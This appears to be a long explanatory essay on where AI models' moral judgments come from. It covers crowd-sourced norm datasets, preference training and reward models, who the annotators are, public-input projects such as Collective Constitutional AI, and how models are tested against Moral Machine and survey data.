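Around 2020, researchers began to collect everyday moral judgments on a large scale. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short stories about everyday life. Crowd workers read each situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb, as if they were teaching a five-year-old how to behave. One rule was that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. The workers produced 292,000 rules about what English speakers in North America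 consider acceptable.

Workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule. Each estimate is one worker's guess about other people's opinions, although the figures resemble polling data. Most rules have only one set of labels, so disagreement among workers can be measured only for a group of 400 rules that each have labels from 50 workers.

According to an appendix that describes the 137 workers as a group, 89% were white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. On average, each would have written more than 2,000 rules. The public dataset omits the annotators' demographics, so for *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the annotators' gender, age and income.

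*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Mechanical Turk workers wrote most of them. The researchers wanted clear-cut cases, so they dropped any that annotators disagreed on. They also used longer stories from Reddit, but only if at least 95% of voters there had reached the same verdict. This filtering would have removed Ruth's case, which a majority vote would have kept with a misleading label. A model could score well on ETHICS without learning where people disagree.

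The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle combined Social Chemistry, part of ETHICS and three other datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi on it and described the work in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Anyone could type an action into Delphi's website and receive a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". In tests, Delphi matched crowd workers' judgments more than 90% of the time.

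In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues objected mainly that Delphi turned descriptions into prescriptions. Workers had recorded what people around them considered rude or wrong, but users read Delphi's answers as verdicts on what is rude or wrong. Talat and colleagues also argued that averaging crowd workers' opinions does not make them morally correct, and that it presents one group's norms as everybody's. This makes the accuracy figure less meaningful, because a model that matched a crowd perfectly would also share all of its prejudices. Delphi's creators acknowledged that their data reflected the views of American crowd workers.

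Developers now rarely build a separate system to give moral verdicts, although researchers still use these datasets to test models. General chatbots pick up moral views from their initial training text. Developers then shape the chatbots' behaviour with comparisons between whole answers and with written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec.

### How chatbots learn from comparisons

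In preference training, an annotator sees two or more answers to the same request and picks the best one. Ruth's daughter might ask a chatbot what to do. Answer A helps her plan the move, while answer B urges her to respect her mother's wishes. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts which one people will prefer. The usual formula is:

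P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The best-fitting scores differ by about 0.41 if 60% of annotators prefer A, and by about 1.39 if 80% do. A closer split produces a smaller gap, so the reward model still carries some information about the minority.

Much of that information can disappear in the final step, when developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's original behaviour. If the chatbot was at first equally likely to give either answer, the standard version of this method, when fully optimised, makes it favour A over B by a factor of e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, it gives answer A 60% of the time, matching the share of annotators who preferred A. With β at 0.1, it gives A about 98% of the time, so users would rarely see B even though two in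 five annotators preferred it.

Evaluations can hide disagreement too. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) cites a chart from OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons. The chart combines people's varied judgments into a single "win rate" against an older model.

Annotators can also choose only from the answers they see. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that if every answer on offer is secular, the data cannot show that anyone wanted the religious reply.

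To see how common this is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, had the polling firm YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers the team selected to reflect contrasting values, such as tradition and secular reasoning. Opinion varied widely in every country. Answers in English from 21 language models were much more uniform and, by the team's measure, matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, on average across models at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

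The team then tested whether the variety affected training. Training on the usual answers barely moved the models towards any of the values tested. After fine-tuning on varied answers, the new models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The test shows that a model can learn a preference only if the answers differ on it. It doesn't measure how many people have that preference, because a language model, not a person, picked the preferred answers and judged the results.

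Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, reduces the need for annotators. A model compares answers using written principles, such as choosing the most respectful one, and developers train the chatbot on those choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is more transparent than relying on crowd workers' choices, because the public can read and debate the principles. Somebody still has to choose the principles, and when Anthropic tested principles from the public, it still used human feedback to teach its models to be helpful.

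### What developers disclose about annotators

The InstructGPT paper describes its annotators in more detail than most papers do. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups among those respondents, ahead of Americans. Although the contractors were few and carefully screened, they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

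Anthropic released a set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness in the same year. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, an average of nearly 1,500 each, so a few people's habits could have had a large effect on the data. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the public version does not show which annotator made each choice.

More recent documents about commercial models disclose less. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company finds workers through data-work platforms, gives them tasks that include choosing between answers, and expects the platforms to pay them fairly. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists data from "human trainers" among its sources. Neither company gives the workers' number, countries or demographics, so outsiders can't tell whether the annotators resemble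 the models' users.

Researchers document their own datasets much better. Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries as their survey. They hired the annotators through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study disagreement directly. But none of this shows who labelled the data for Meta's own products.

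### How much annotators' backgrounds matter

In *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues tested whose views the older datasets reflect. They asked 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries to judge examples from datasets including Social Chemistry, then compared the answers with the original labels and with the outputs of models such as Delphi. The labels and outputs were closest to the answers of people who were white, young, college-educated and from English-speaking countries. The volunteers chose to take part through a research website, so the sample does not represent any of the 87 countries. The results are still good evidence that different annotators would have produced different labels.

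Davani and colleagues recruited more than 4,000 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive pieces of text were. Ratings differed substantially between regions, and people's moral concerns, especially about care and purity, partly explained the differences. This suggests that nationality is a rough stand-in for those concerns. An annotator in Lagos and one in Toronto who both care little about purity may rate a joke similarly.

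Demographic traits predict individual labels poorly. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), Hu and Collier found that annotators' demographic, social and behavioural traits explained less than 10% of the variation in several datasets of subjective labels. Labels also vary because the texts differ, so this figure is not the share of disagreement between annotators that the traits explain.

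Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group call a remark offensive. Group membership then accounts for only 4% of the variance in the answers, and the other 96% is disagreement within the groups. Yet a company that labels remarks by majority vote would record this one as offensive if it hired only from the first group and as harmless if it hired only from the second. Recruitment can therefore decide the label even when an annotator's background is a weak predictor of that person's answer.

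Kirk and colleagues examined the same problem with chatbots' answers. They had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the replies, often on subjects such as religion or abortion. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But with samples of only 100 people, chance alone changed the rankings considerably, so the regional shifts may be partly noise.

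The researchers then simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. They drew groups from the American sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that other people liked less. Groups of 100 white people did slightly better for the population as a whole than mixed groups of the same size, but worse for people who were not white. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared.

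### Asking a wider public

Since 2023, several developers and research groups have asked larger numbers of people how AI should behave. These organizations differ in who they could reach and what they did with the answers.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a quota sample of 1,002 adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not match it on race, because the survey firm's tools did not cover it. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because an unscreened trial had produced poor data. They assumed that this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but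 that leaves a large minority who had not.

Participants voted on statements about how the chatbot should behave and could add their own. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723, while one with 95% and 50% would score only 0.48.

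*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring offers some protection against this, because a large group cannot outvote a smaller one. But it protects only the groups that the software identifies, so people with an unusual view who are spread across both groups can still lose every vote.

The researchers trained one model with the public constitution and another with Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public one placed more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine areas tested. These results show that public principles need not make a model less capable, but they don't measure how closely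 the model follows those principles. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this project to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop other forms of public input. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the teams found it hard to recruit people across the digital divide. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how one team held text-based discussions with Americans about how chatbots should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Participants wrote their own answers to open questions and voted on other people's. GPT-4 turned points of agreement into draft rules, which the team revised using feedback from experts and further participants. Each of the three projects involved 1,500 to 1,600 people, took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000.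 Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the final rules.

Konya and colleagues balanced their samples against the census, but only about 7% of participants were Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population. This gap alone could not have created the majorities, because even if every Hispanic participant had opposed the medical rules, correcting their share would have reduced support only from 75% to about 65%. The researchers also report at least 70% support in every group they examined, but they examined only groups with at least 100 members. A final sample of 1,000 would have included about 70 Hispanic people, so the claim of support across ethnic groups is not based on a separate result for them.

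The participants were also less religious than Americans in general and more excited about AI. Their excitement about AI may matter more, because people who are wary of chatbots might want stricter rules or none at all. Background made a difference on vaccines, the most divisive subject, where 87% of Democrats supported the rules, compared with 72% of Republicans. Support also rose after people went through the rules one by one, so the final figures reflect the views of informed participants rather than the public as it is.

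For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared people's preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 sensitive requests. They had to be able to read English, which probably excluded most people in some of those countries. A language model applying the Model Spec ranked the same answers, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. This is not a fully independent check on the Model Spec, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences.

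OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, it adopted some and rejected or postponed others. The reviewers considered risks that individual participants could not see, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

Participants had also written and rated criteria for a good answer, and OpenAI released these criteria in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides a full version that keeps conflicting criteria and a core version with at most four compatible criteria per request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral commentary, while others wanted the answer to mention patriarchal power. Under the core version, a good answer has a neutral tone and mentions gender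 equality. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

For each request, the criteria came from an average of about 17 people, too few to represent one country, let alone 19. When the researchers tested the criteria on new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result was similar for new participants. The criteria therefore capture some shared preferences, but they predict an individual's choice only weakly.

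| Project | Who could take part | Countries | People | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | English speakers on Prolific | Participants born in 75 | 1,500 | Trained no model, but showed that the choice of raters changes which model wins |
| Collective Constitutional AI (Huang and colleagues) | Survey-panel members familiar with AI | 1 | 1,002 | Less social bias, equal ability |
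| Collective dialogues (Konya and colleagues) | Prolific members | 1 | 1,500–1,600 per project | None tested; produced written rules |
| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | Annotators from a labelling platform | 5 | 3,603 | Separate tests showed that varied answers improve training |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | People who could read English | 19 | About 1,000 | Changed the Model Spec; effect on behaviour not reported |

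The most international samples are not the most representative. PRISM includes people born in 75 countries, but Kirk and colleagues say it is still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Only its British and American samples were designed to match a national population, and they did so imperfectly. Community Alignment is more multilingual, with 66% of its comparisons in languages other than English. Its creators also selected groups of annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each of the five countries, but these groups include only 2,215 of the 3,603 people. The researchers avoid calling the groups representative because they did not match them on education or region, as they had in the YouGov survey.

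## Testing language models against human survey answers

Developers disclose little about who labels their data, but anyone with access to a finished model can ask it moral questions and compare its answers with people's. Researchers often use the Moral Machine for this, because its data are public and its dilemmas are easy to write out as text.

### How the test works

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) follows the usual procedure. Software generates 10,000 crash dilemmas that vary the website's nine attributes, and the model chooses which group the car should spare in each. The researcher calculates nine AMCEs from the model's choices, as Awad and colleagues did for visitors, and measures their distance from the visitors' AMCEs. The distance formula is the one Awad's team used to compare countries, applied to raw AMCEs instead of standardised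 scores. A distance of zero would mean the model matched the visitors' average preference on every attribute.

An example with two attributes shows how the measure behaves. The visitors' AMCEs were 0.49 for sparing the young and 0.06 for staying on course. Suppose that a model has the same two preferences but holds them more strongly, with AMCEs of 0.89 and 0.36:

distance = √((0.89 − 0.49)² + (0.36 − 0.06)²) = √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.50

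A program that chose at random in every dilemma would have an AMCE of zero for both attributes, which would put it at a distance of √(0.49² + 0.06²), or 0.49, from the human answers. That is slightly closer than a model that agrees with people on both attributes. A distance therefore means little unless it is compared with the distance for random guessing.

### Early results

Takemoto (2024) first ran a test of this kind in English. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) extended it to the website's ten languages with 6,500 dilemmas. Llama 3 70B tended to save the smaller group, pets rather than humans, and people of lower rather than higher status. GPT-3.5 also tended to save the smaller group, although Takemoto had found the opposite. Vida and colleagues suspect that the difference came from the instructions. Takemoto had asked which case was "better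 for autonomous driving", while they told the model only that it was a self-driving car and had to choose. If they are right, a few words in the prompt can reverse a model's preference for saving more lives, which visitors from all 130 countries in the website's data shared.

Three of the models in the ten-language study answered more or less at random, so their results give a baseline for guessing. Vida and colleagues report an average error per attribute, which has to be multiplied by three to give the distance across nine attributes. The distance for guessing is about 1.0. Kim and colleagues later measured the distance directly for three models.

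| Model | Approximate distance from visitors | Study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | Kim and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.9 | Vida and colleagues |
| Random answers | 1.0 | Vida and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | Kim and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.1 to 1.2 | Vida and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.2 | Kim and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.0 | Vida and colleagues |

The comparison is rough because the studies may have calculated the human values slightly differently. But it suggests that the choices of the best of these models were only a little closer to the visitors' preferences than random choices would be.

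### Larger models and more languages

In a 2026 study, Takemoto tested 75 model versions with 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The distance between the models' answers and the visitors' fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models, although the sizes of closed models such as GPT and Claude are outside estimates. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering also gave answers closer to the visitors', especially the smaller models.

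Takemoto concludes that larger models have better moral judgment and suggests using the trend to choose models for safety-critical work. The data support the narrower claim that larger models better reproduce the average choices of the website's visitors. Some of these models may also have learned more of what has been published about the Moral Machine.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin et al., 2024) covers more languages than any other test, comparing 19 models with Moral Machine visitors' choices in 107 languages. Most models did not match human preferences closely, which makes it less reassuring that they did about as well in languages with little training text as in widely used ones.

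Ng and Kasneci adapted the dilemmas to a robot that must choose whom to help first, for example a chief executive or a homeless patient when both need rehabilitation. They put these choices to four models in the main languages of the United States, Mexico, China and Japan. They then checked whether each model favoured the larger group, the young or people of higher status more strongly in the countries where the website's visitors had done so. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no relation, the four models together scored 0.09 over 57,600 decisions. The researchers classified the models as following the expected order well in about 31% of the English and Spanish tests but only 18% of the Chinese and Japanese ones.

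A fixed rule can produce some of that gap. American and Mexican visitors preferred saving the larger group more strongly than Chinese and Japanese visitors did. A model that always helps the larger group in English will therefore seem sensitive to American preferences whenever its Chinese or Japanese answers vary. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that choices about who should die may not carry over to choices about who gets help first. GPT-4o's choices depended heavily on the type of work. It often favoured the lower-status person in care settings and the higher-status person in services such as ticket rebooking.

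### What a short distance means

A language model can match the Moral Machine results more closely than its competitors do without being better aligned with human values, because the visitors who produced those results were mostly young men who had found a game online. Their choices gave an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for age of 0.49. If a representative sample would have given 0.35, a model that matched the public exactly would score worse than one that matched the visitors. Nobody knows whether the true figure is lower, so we can't tell which model should score higher.

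The forced choice causes a separate problem. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment for children and elderly people, about 80% did. A model that ignored age but matched the visitors on the other eight attributes would have a distance of 0.49, about half the distance for guessing. The test counts ignoring age as an error, but Ruth would say the model had got it right.

Some models refuse to answer. Llama 2 rejected every dilemma that Vida and colleagues gave it, in one case replying that it could not make decisions that would harm any living being. The researchers had to drop it from the analysis because an AMCE cannot be calculated from refusals. The test results therefore leave out models that refuse to choose, just as the human data leave out people who object to the question.

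### Assigned identities

Kim and colleagues also asked models to answer as particular kinds of people, using instructions such as "You are a very religious person", and compared opposite identities with the corresponding groups of visitors. The visitors' politics made little difference to their choices, but GPT-4o's preferences as a conservative and as a progressive were 0.48 apart on the distance measure used to compare models with people. GPT-4o tended to save people of higher status when answering as a conservative and people of lower status when answering as a progressive. No group of visitors tended to save people of lower status.

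Some exaggeration is to be expected because the prompt gives the model only one trait, while real progressives also differ in age, religion and temperament, which dilutes the effect of their politics. Even so, an assigned identity did not reliably make the answers more realistic. In 8 of 14 cases, GPT-4o matched the group it was imitating less well than it had matched visitors in general without an identity. GPT-3.5 came closer with an assigned identity in 13 of the 14 cases, so the effect depends on the model.

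### Same verdict, different reasons

A model can agree with people about what is wrong but disagree about why. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts and reasons for 500 cases from the ETHICS dataset. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases, about the same rate at which the annotators agreed with one another.

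In one case, someone is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth and answers, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the cases about excuses, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did, and harm, respect and justice more often.

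Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both sides cited by the number that either side cited. If an annotator picks harm and honesty and a model picks harm and respect, the overlap is one-third. For excuses, the average overlap between people and models was only 0.235, but the annotators' overlap with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.265. The shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is better evidence of a real difference, because random disagreement would not move all the models in the same direction.

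The five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so people elsewhere might give reasons closer to or further from the models' reasons. Machidon and colleagues also caution that the reason a model gives may not be what produced its verdict.

### The language of the reasoning

When a model's verdict changes between English and Chinese, the cause could be the language of the story or the language the model writes its reasoning in. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the two separately. They gave nine models 847 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 cases adapted from a Chinese dataset. Each model judged the cases in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language.

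On the Reddit disputes, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of people a model condemned by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.5 points. The figures for the Chinese cases were nearly the same. The effect of the reasoning language varied widely between models. It was over 20 points for Ernie, a Chinese model, and under 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.

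These are net changes, in which many reversals cancel out. On the Reddit disputes, changing the story's language reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese cases, it reversed clearly more for four of the nine models. Someone asking a chatbot about a quarrel with their parents gets a single verdict, so the reversals matter more to them than the net change does.

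The experiment does not establish why the reasoning language matters. The Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as the English, so the models may have taken less into account. Some models also did not follow instructions to reason in English. When Li and colleagues told models to write in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the differences shrank but did not disappear.

The study also found that models were more lenient than the forum's users, condemning 40% of the Reddit posters on average when the users had condemned 54%. But these users chose to pass judgment on strangers, and Li and colleagues accept that the users are not a representative sample. The public might well be more lenient than the forum too.

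### Tests against national surveys

National opinion surveys offer a benchmark with better samples. Santurkar and colleagues used one in 2023 to show that models' opinions could differ substantially from those of American demographic groups. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international surveys, to compare the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution in each country. The models' answers were most similar to those of people in Western countries.

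Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, tested 20 models released between 2020 and 2025 against the World Values Survey's questions on 19 moral topics in 55 countries and a 2013 Pew survey with eight moral questions in 39 countries. They prompted each model to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason about whether the behaviour was acceptable there, and give a score from −1 to 1, rather than give its own opinion. Claude 3 Opus did best on the World Values Survey, with a correlation of 0.90 between its scores and the survey averages, followed by GPT-4o at 0.89. Averaged over all the models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world.

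Part of a 0.90 correlation across 55 cultures requires no knowledge of any particular country, because people nearly everywhere condemn some acts more than others. If differences between topics accounted for half of the variation in the survey averages, a model that gave each topic's world average for every country would already reach a correlation of 0.71. A constant error also doesn't affect correlation, so a model that overestimated every country's permissiveness by the same amount would get the same score as one that didn't.

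The survey figures are also flawed, because Mohammadi and colleagues counted refusals and "don't know" answers as neutral. In a country where many people will not discuss a sensitive topic with an interviewer, this pulls the average towards the middle, and a model that correctly predicted strong disapproval would be penalised.

The tests with better samples use less relevant questions. An interviewer might ask a respondent whether divorce can ever be justified. Her answer would not show whether she wants a chatbot to explain divorce law to her neighbour, and it would be even less informative about how she thinks a car should behave. None of these tests combines a good national sample with questions about what machines should do.

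### Models as stand-in respondents

If a model can predict a country's average answer, researchers might be tempted to survey the model instead of the people. Some already do this openly, asking a model to answer as hundreds of different people. These synthetic respondents can match the overall average and still misrepresent the individuals who make it up.

Suppose that 55% of conservatives and 45% of progressives support a policy, and that the two groups are the same size. A model that exaggerates the difference, as GPT-4o did with political identities, might simulate 90% support among conservatives and 10% among progressives. The simulated average would be 50%, which matches the real one, but the figure for each group would be off by 35 percentage points. A researcher who checked only the average would miss these errors.

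Simulated people's answers can also vary too little. Ng and Kasneci ran every robot dilemma 100 times for each country, model and style of prompt. In about half of these sets, the answers were the same or nearly the same every time. If 60% of Mexicans would help a child before a grandparent, 100 answers that all favor the child identify the majority correctly but leave out the other 40%, and adding more runs would not fix this.

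Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found a similar loss of variety when they asked language models for the moral of a story. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and collected 588 morals from people in 14 language groups. They also asked models to answer as native speakers from the same countries. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote morals that were close in meaning to people's, and human judges preferred them. But the models' morals varied much less between languages and drew on a narrower set of values.

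People's answers differed little between languages. On a scale where 1 means identical, the morals two people gave for the same story had an average similarity of 0.42 if they used different languages and 0.43 if they used the same one, a gap that could be due to chance. Most of the human variation was therefore between individuals. Wu and Piper had replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked like a chatbot's work. This could have made people seem less like the models than they are, although the researchers report that restoring those answers did not change the results.

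### Correcting a model for each country

Other researchers have tried to move a model's answers closer to those of a given country. Describing the country's values in the prompt has little effect. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues tried this with the model Phi-4 in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), and the average distance between its answers and those of Moral Machine visitors in 20 countries fell from 0.454 to 0.452.

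Their own method, DISCA, has the model judge each dilemma as four people from the country: one young, one middle-aged, one older and one typical of the whole population. The descriptions come from World Values Survey data. DISCA averages the four answers, accounting for how strongly the model favours each option, and then pulls the result towards earlier decisions for the same country. It reduced the distance by 10% to 24% for six of seven models and by 3% for the smallest.

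Part of this improvement comes from making the answers less extreme, which reduces the measured distance, as the coin-tossing example showed. For two of the models, the corrected preferences were still uncorrelated or negatively correlated with those of the visitors. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, got 21% closer but still spared the larger group less often than people in every country did.

A better test of whether the method captures a country's values is to give it another country's profile. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, DISCA reduced the distance by at least 0.067, and using the wrong profile undid no more than 0.003 of that reduction. With a larger version of the model, the wrong profile increased the distance by about 0.02. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes only modest use of the country profile it is given.

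DISCA takes its four people from a survey that covers whole populations, but its score depends on the choices of the Moral Machine website's young volunteers. Making a model answer more like a country's older people could therefore lower its score, even if the change was a real improvement. Ng and Kasneci's most successful prompts included hints about each country's tendencies, but they based the hints on the same Moral Machine scores that they used to grade the answers. The improvement therefore shows mainly that the models could follow a hint.

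### Why the tests cannot identify a cause

Comparing a finished model's answers with those of a group of people shows how similar they are, but not where the model's answers came from. A model that favours the young as strongly as the website's visitors did might have learned this from its annotators, many of whom are also young and educated, or equally from novels, news reports or articles about the Moral Machine. The weaker results for non-Western countries in the survey tests also have several possible explanations, including a shortage of text about those countries and larger errors in the surveys.

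Some of the results are also hard to explain by biased data alone. According to Vida and colleagues, the small and large versions of Llama 3 had considerably different preferences despite having the same training data. GPT-3.5 appeared to reverse its preference for saving more people when researchers changed the instructions.

A developer could test whether unrepresentative annotators change a model's moral answers by training copies of the same model that differ only in who judged the training examples. Some copies would learn from the usual annotators and others from a probability sample of the public, and all would then be tested on the same dilemmas. Anthropic used a similar design to compare a public constitution with its own, but varied the written principles instead of the annotators.

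## From collected preferences to a decision rule

A chatbot's moral answers may come from its annotators, its training text or the wording of a prompt, so it is hard to tell how much a skewed sample contributed. The sample's effect is easier to trace when a system calculates its decisions directly from survey answers. Researchers have built such prototypes for driverless cars and kidney transplants.

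### Averaging 1.3 million voters

Philosophers have not agreed on how a car should choose between victims, so *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the car should follow society's opinion. The first of four steps was to collect 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website, whom the paper calls voters.

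In the second step, software learned a model of each voter. It described every outcome with 23 numbers, which record how many characters of each type are at risk, how many there are in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. It then estimated how much weight the voter gave to each number. An outcome's score is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights, and the voter is more likely to choose the outcome with the higher score:

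P(voter chooses A over B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a 50% chance and a difference of 1 into an 84% chance.

The third step averaged the weights of all the voters, because a car in an emergency would not have time to evaluate 1.3 million separate models. In the fourth step, the car would use the average weights to score the outcomes still possible and choose the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intended this procedure only for cases that neither evasive action nor the law could settle.

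The skew in the website's audience enters the data in the first step, and the third step preserves it by counting every voter equally. Ruth never saw the site, so her preferences aren't included. Suppose that younger people give sparing the young a weight of +1, older people give it −0.5, and everyone gives sparing people who cross legally a weight of 0.6. If 90% of the voters are younger, the average weight for age is 0.85. That exceeds 0.6, so the car saves a jaywalking child and kills an adult who has a green light. If younger people make up only 60% of the public, a representative sample would give an average of 0.40, and the car would save the adult. The skewed sample reverses the decision whenever the child is jaywalking, but makes no difference when the child has the green light.

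Replacing the equal weights with population weights would be easy to program, but only about a fifth of visitors completed the survey about themselves, so nobody knows how much weight the rest should get.

Counting voters equally doesn't give them equal influence either, because people who choose more consistently get larger weights. For example, 60 voters might lean slightly towards the child, with a weight of 0.2, and choose the child 58% of the time, while another 40 lean strongly towards the old person, with a weight of −1, and choose the old person 84% of the time. The average weight is −0.28, so the car saves the old person although most voters lean towards the child. Some people would welcome this because the 40 seem surer of their view, but a voter can also be consistent by following one easy rule without much thought.

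Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the outcome with the highest average score would win under almost any reasonable voting rule, so they do not have to choose between rules. The proof applies to the averaged model, after the software has merged the voters into one, so it provides little evidence about whether merging them was fair.

The reported accuracy of 98.2% is how often the averaged model agreed with an estimated vote among the individual models, over 3,000 test dilemmas with two options each. It shows that averaging lost little information about the individual models, but it doesn't measure how well those models described the voters or whether the voters resembled the public.

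The individual models may be unreliable, because the software had an average of only 14 choices per voter to estimate 23 weights. In simulations with 20 features, the collective decision was correct 74.6% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 88.2% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 may be too few and that some visitors were hasty or poorly informed, but they expect much of this noise to cancel out in the average. Averaging does cancel out random errors, but not a leaning that most visitors share. The limitations they discuss don't include who the visitors were.

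Some of the same researchers worked on a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides where to send donated food. Its voters were a few dozen representatives of donors and recipients, volunteers and employees. Many judged up to 100 pairs of options, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. The researchers had to decide who should have a say before they collected any answers, whereas the Moral Machine's voters were whoever found the website.

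### How averaging treats a minority

Suppose a rule depends on a single attribute, such as age. If 70% of voters give sparing the young a weight of +1 and 30% give it −1, the average is +0.4, so the car saves the younger person every time and the 30% never get the outcome they prefer.

With several attributes, the two groups will agree about some crashes, and the average can fall somewhere between them. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what happens to the minority. They assume that everyone within a group has the same weights, and treat each group's weights as an arrow of length one. The wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The average is a third arrow between them, closer to the majority's, and it determines who wins:

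share of disputes the minority wins = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Choices on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
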